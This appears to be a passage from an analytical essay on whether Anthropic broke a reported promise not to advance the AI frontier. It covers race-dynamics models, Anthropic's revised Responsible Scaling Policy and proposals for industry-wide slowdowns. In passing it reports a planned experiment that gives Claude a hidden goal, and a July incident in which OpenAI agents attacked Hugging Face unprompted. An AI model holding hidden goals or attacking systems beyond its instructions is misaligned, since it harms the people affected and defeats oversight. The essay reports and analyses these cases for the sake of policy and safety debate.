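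### If the assurances were vaguer than reported

Anthropic's defenders in 2024 mostly argued that the company had never made the commitment. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call* that he had talked regularly with many senior staff before he joined and had never heard it. He remembered people saying that they wanted to think carefully about releases and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety, but he had clearly understood these as thoughts about strategy. He attributed the confusion to "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone".

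Another commenter said that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the belief as widespread in 2022. Hubinger read the quotation privately and disagreed about what it meant. It remains private, so readers can't judge for themselves.

Retelling could explain how a vague remark became a firm promise by the time it reached the wider community, but not what Moskovitz and Gwern believed, since both had talked to Amodei directly. They may have inferred more than he said, or he may have been unclear. He may also have made the promise sincerely and later changed his mind.

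A change of policy would weaken the charge more than any argument about the word "anyone". Gwern's conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and the deck came after it. One commenter suggested that Anthropic had intended not to push the frontier until about the middle of 2022, then changed course in late 2022 or early 2023 when competition intensified. If so, Amodei could have been sincere both with Gwern in October and with investors in the spring. Anthropic would still have owed an explanation to people who were relying on the old policy, and it doesn't appear to have given them one.

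In the LessWrong discussion of the June 2024 post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a rule against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic reportedly answered that it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. If the commenter's account is accurate, it shows Anthropic's position in 2024, but not what Amodei had told people two years earlier.

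By then Anthropic had adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules on the safeguards its models require as they grow more capable. These rules work differently from the reported assurance. If Anthropic had a harmless model that was far better than anyone else's, it would have to wait under the assurance but could release the model at once under the policy. If a competitor had already released a model that could help people make biological weapons, the assurance would let Anthropic release an equally dangerous one, but the policy would forbid it because it makes no exception for a competitor's recklessness.

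There is a good argument that the policy is the better rule, since it is based on the harm a model could do. But some forum members had read it as an addition to a limit they believed in, rather than a replacement for it. They learned from the launch of Claude 3 that the earlier limit had gone, or had never existed.

Commenters on *Anthropic AI made the right call* also discussed how much a company owes people who have misunderstood it. One said Anthropic's staff might have spread a false belief, noticed it and left it alone because it was useful, or hardly been aware of it. The belief could have helped Anthropic recruit, because engineers who worry about AI risk would prefer an employer that isn't racing. This commenter thought a company trying to build such powerful technology should look for misunderstandings and correct them, even though people don't normally expect that of a business.

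Others found it hard to believe that anyone had relied on the assurance. One argued that almost no commercial organisation with billions of dollars invested in it could keep a promise never to advance the state of the art. A critic of Anthropic agreed that the company was likely to break the promise, but said it had seemed more plausible before ChatGPT, when less money was at stake. In the discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, someone suggested treating any statement from an AI company as a description of its current intentions, unless a court or regulator could enforce it. By that standard, Amodei's assurances and his company's prediction to investors both deserved little weight.

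### The critical histories of 2025

Two long essays in 2025 reviewed Anthropic's record. One, posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong, argues that the company's founders had been speeding up AI development since their time at OpenAI. It quotes TechCrunch's report on the deck as a sign of "degrading commitments". Its author says Anthropic hid the plan from the safety community until a journalist revealed it.

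This makes an ordinary practice sound more sinister than it is, since companies rarely publish a pitch deck while they are still raising money. The author is more convincing when he says that the plan clashed with what people in the safety community had come to expect. He also admits that none of Anthropic's releases up to October 2024 was a major advance on the state of the art, and that one could argue it had kept its original commitments. He himself describes the essay as one-sided.

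The essay also includes a passage from Hao's book that may help explain the deck's prediction. One of the people who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that scaling laws meant the cost of training frontier models would keep rising, so "we're on a clock". By Hao's account, the group saw a narrowing window in which to start a competitor. The prediction made to investors a few years later follows from the same idea. If the window was already narrowing in 2020, it might well have closed by 2026, and the founders may have sincerely believed what they wrote.

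The other essay, on the EA Forum, lists promises that its author thinks Anthropic's leaders have broken. It overlaps with much of the 2024 argument but relies on the private assurances rather than the deck. It also cites Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive who reportedly came away with the same impression as Moskovitz. The author says this hadn't been reported before and protects most of his sources, so outsiders can't check how Singh's account reached him. The essay also recounts a conversation in which Anthropic employees described the limit as "our de facto strategic priorities at the time" rather than as a policy or commitment.

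The same essay recounts that some departing employees had signed agreements not to criticise Anthropic or reveal that they had signed. After this became public in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said Anthropic was removing such terms and would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Until then, former employees' silence was poor evidence that nobody inside had heard the assurances.

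Neither essay adds to what we know about the slides. The writers seem to have had no more access to the deck than other readers did, so the essays should not count as independent sources for its contents.

An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied on LessWrong to the essay about the founders. The employee thought many of its factual claims were wrong, did not consider Hao a reliable source on Anthropic, and said they would have quit long before if the essay's picture were accurate. They had no time for a detailed answer and did not discuss the deck. The reply shows that at least one well-informed insider disagrees with the essay, but it doesn't help readers judge any particular claim.

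An early investor also replied, accepting that it was fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. But he didn't think refusing would have stopped Anthropic. He said the founders could have raised the same money from venture capital firms, perhaps at a better price. As he understood it, they had gone to sympathetic investors because they didn't want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their initial strategy. By the Series C, Anthropic needed more money than such investors were likely to provide, and Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, led the round.

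## Whether seeking a lead can serve safety

A company that fears a race can still have an honest reason for wanting to win it. The reported extracts of the deck don't give one. They describe a model, a budget and a business opportunity, with nothing about how a lead would make AI safer. But Anthropic has since published most of the pieces of an argument that would reconcile the deck with its mission. Put together, the argument has four premises:

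1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Research on making AI safe needs the strongest models.
3. A leading company can influence its competitors' habits and governments' laws.
4. A company with a lead has time to be careful.

If all four hold, investors who pay for a frontier model are also paying for safety.

### The premises one by one

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is plausible as a claim about whether powerful AI will arrive, but it leaves open when, and competition from Anthropic may bring the date forward. Amodei more or less concedes this in a sequel published in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes a "real tension" because a leader can pull other companies towards better practices but "being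 ahead also accelerates the field".

Whether Anthropic's presence helps depends on the relative size of these two effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first company to build very powerful AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, or 10 per cent if that company is Anthropic. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, its presence lowers the overall risk from 20 per cent to about 17. But if the extra competition raises every company's risk by a fifth, to 24 per cent for the others and 12 for Anthropic, the overall risk returns to 20 per cent and the benefit is cancelled. If competitors also copied Anthropic's safety methods, and this alone cut their risk to 15 per cent, the extra competition could raise every company's risk by half before Anthropic did net harm. Both effects are hard to measure, so people who agree on all the known facts can still disagree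 about whether Anthropic should exist.

The premise that safety research needs capable models has better support. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an experiment that Evan Hubinger was planning at Anthropic in 2023. He wanted to give a version of Claude a hidden goal, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and see whether the standard training on human preferences would remove it. The experiment needs a model that can deceive people. Amodei says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 for the same reason. He thought the models of the time were too weak to study for these risks, and he compares the attempt to learning about human psychology from bacteria.

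He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which weakens the case for building stronger ones quickly. If researchers already have years of useful work to do on existing models, they can do it while progress slows, as Amodei proposes. Most of these experiments also need only a model near the frontier, not the best in the world. And safety research gets a small part of the computing power that the argument is supposed to justify. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the share at about 6 per cent of the computing it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Still, 6 per cent of a very large budget may be more than a small safety laboratory could afford.

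Amodei calls the influence premise the "Race to the Top". He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds in a footnote that this also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

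The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is running two races at once and draws its competitors into both. They may copy its safety practices, but they also try to match its models. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade, especially since a company could set the same example from second place. The influence premise therefore better supports staying near the front, which is roughly what people remembered Anthropic promising before 2023, than gaining the large lead described in the deck.

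That leaves the premise about time, which is the only one that needs a lead as such.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

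A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the most capable is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can still win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile when

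*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ / *e*

So the leader can be as safe as Δ/*e* (up to a maximum of 1) before the follower has a reason to take the risk. This formula is a mathematical version of the premise about time. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with an advantage of 0.8 can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster, while an advantage of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance.

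More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is µ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so it halves when the number rises from two to five. The formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive for the overall chance of disaster gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Skill varies as much as safety (µ = 1) | Skill varies four times as much (µ = 4) |
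|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 42% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 67% | 27% |

When skill varies more, large gaps between teams are more common, and a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety. Lower enmity between teams also helps, because a trailing team that doesn't much mind losing won't take risks to avoid it.

Less obviously, knowledge can increase the danger. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if everyone knows everyone's capability, but 50 per cent if nobody knows even their own. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, since only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. AI companies publish their test results and outsiders rank them, so the industry is probably closer to the case in which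 everyone knows everyone's capability.

In this model, a follower that catches up with the leader raises the risk of disaster unless it then gets a long way ahead, which is a problem for the deck's plan. In early 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, and Anthropic wanted money to close the gap. Suppose OpenAI's advantage was 0.8 and the new money cut it to 0.1. At full enmity, the chance of disaster would rise from 20 per cent to 90 per cent. To bring it back down to 20 per cent, Anthropic would have to pass OpenAI and build up an advantage of 0.8 itself.

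Anthropic could reply that it would be more careful than OpenAI with the same lead. The model can't represent this difference, because all its teams have the same preferences. If losing bothers Anthropic less than it bothers other companies, Anthropic would also be less dangerous as a follower.

### Where the industry differs from the model

In the model, the race has a single winner, and only the winner's AI can do damage. In practice, AI companies release new systems every few months, and a careless company in fifth place can still cause an accident, so a leader's caution protects people less than it does in the model. On the other hand, a small accident may frighten everyone into taking more care before a larger one. That can't happen in the model, because the race ends with the first AI.

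Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team's capability is fixed at the start. In reality, a lead can prompt rivals to raise money to catch up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the size of the winner's advantage affects whether any agreement makes sense. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower uses the pause to speed up. The larger the prize looks, the harder it is for both sides to stop, and a company that tells investors nobody will catch the winners makes the prize look larger.

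Precautions don't always slow a company down, and some may help it compete. Businesses may prefer a model that is less likely to leak data or ignore instructions, and Anthropic told investors that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. This incentive is probably stronger for faults that customers notice than for rare catastrophes that would mostly hurt other people.

The assumption most favourable to Anthropic is that a leader spends its whole advantage on safety. In the model, it does so because finishing early brings no extra reward. But a company with a better AI model can sell it, so every month of delay costs money. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. Anthropic wouldn't lose all of that revenue in a six-month pause, since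 customers could keep using the older models, but many would try a competitor's new one.

In its draft prospectus, quoted by Wang and Soni, Anthropic said that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It also released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei's September essay. The timing proves little, even if it looks bad. Anthropic must have finished most of the work on Opus before he published the essay, and he had not proposed to stop releasing models. A better test is whether the company has ever made sacrifices for caution. Amodei says that it has given up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points". In his reply, thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

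David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". Investors who accept have been warned of that risk, but they will still want a return.

### A pause that depends on a lead

Until February 2026, Anthropic's stated rule on pausing applied regardless of its position in the race. The original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to pause training stronger models if it was scaling up too fast to follow "the necessary safety procedures". Anthropic dropped this requirement in version 3.0. Semafor, citing TIME, quotes one executive's explanation that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

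Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues at more length that the danger to the public depends on what all the companies do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also identifies this collective action problem as the main justification for the change. Anthropic admitted that the situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

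An appendix lists what Anthropic will still do, depending on its competitors. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defines as ones that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
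| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety | Delay until Anthropic's own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead, without strong protections | No commitment to delay |

Press accounts usually mention only the condition about a lead, but Anthropic also promised to wait if all its competitors are careful. The appendix omits the last row, which describes the case people worry about most. The policy matches the race model quite closely, since a company with a comfortable lead takes precautions but one with a reckless rival close behind doesn't promise to.

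Anthropic kept some checks for that case. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' models are dangerous too, it has to explain this in a published report that includes a comparison of its competitors. The chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group meant to hold the company to its mission, must all approve the report. The policy no longer forbids a reckless decision, but these requirements may still make one embarrassing for the company.

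By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the July version still has an appendix on competitors. As far as outsiders can tell, the promise to delay has not been tested, since Anthropic said in November that none of its models had crossed the threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research.

### Leads of weeks and pauses of years

Amodei thinks an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. First place on Epoch AI's index has typically lasted about seven weeks. A leader that used its whole lead for caution would get less than a seventh of the time Amodei wants, and one that stopped for a year on its own would resume about ten months behind.

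If caution depends on a lead, the condition is seldom met. The policy doesn't define "significant lead", and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has one. It would also need clear evidence about models its competitors haven't released, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to know which situation applies. Longer leads may happen. In June 2026 Anthropic expected competitors to need six to twelve months to match its Mythos model. But even that would barely reach the lower end of Amodei's range, and only if the company gave up the whole lead.

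The September essay is consistent with this arithmetic. Amodei argued that AI's growing role in building its successors had sharply accelerated progress since the summer. He also cited the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, agreements among companies in democratic countries to limit their pace, and then agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

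In his close reading of the October prospectus, thezvi concludes that Anthropic will not pace the frontier on its own and that it considers everything beyond the evaluators useless unless the whole industry joins in. This matches the essay, but it goes a little too far if it suggests that Anthropic accepts no disadvantage on its own, since Yeni Şafak quotes a warning in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In November, Amodei also reported voluntary first steps towards a law he was proposing, which would include limits on AI systems improving themselves. The evaluators have started work too, though thezvi says they have less than the full "employee-like access" Amodei promised, because companies have trade secrets to protect.

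So by late 2026 Anthropic no longer relied on the premise that a lead would provide time, or at least as much time as it thought necessary. It argued instead that companies should slow down together.

### Slowing down together

If the top few companies agree to slow down, the lead that matters is their lead over everyone outside the agreement, rather than the gap between first and second place. Their lead over open-weight models has been about four months. That is still much less than a year, but followers who learn from the leaders' methods and outputs would probably slow down as well.

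A scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, described by Lawfare, would make the size of the lead matter even less. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models once they are notified. Work resumes after the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. A company one week ahead could then stop for a year without being overtaken, because its competitors would have to stop at the same point.

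Such an agreement could be illegal in the United States, where competitors who jointly restrict output or slow innovation may break antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A company that pauses on its own faces little antitrust risk, since a case of this kind requires an agreement, but each company then has to trust the others to follow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

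Governments could solve both problems by imposing the same limits on everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as saying that regulation would be the most effective method because it covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Fortune (2026) reported that in July he had joined more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies in asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

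The American Conservative objects that such rules would mostly hurt newcomers, who can't afford to comply as easily as Anthropic can. This is a serious worry because a law that slowed everyone's progress could make the deck's prediction come true by keeping the leaders ahead. Rules could reduce the problem by applying only to companies with very capable models, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. But the limits would still apply to a newcomer that reached the frontier, just when it was about to catch up.

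An international agreement would be harder still. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) noted in July that US companies and officials fear slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Amodei would start with narrow bans, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, and considers a speed limit on AI self-improvement much more difficult. He offers the nuclear arms treaties as a precedent for such a limit. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but China and the United States would both have to let them in.

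Neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed eager to slow AI development. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". He also thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate the frontier. If he's right, they could begin to slow down before any treaty or law, each choosing to pause and watching whether the other does the same.
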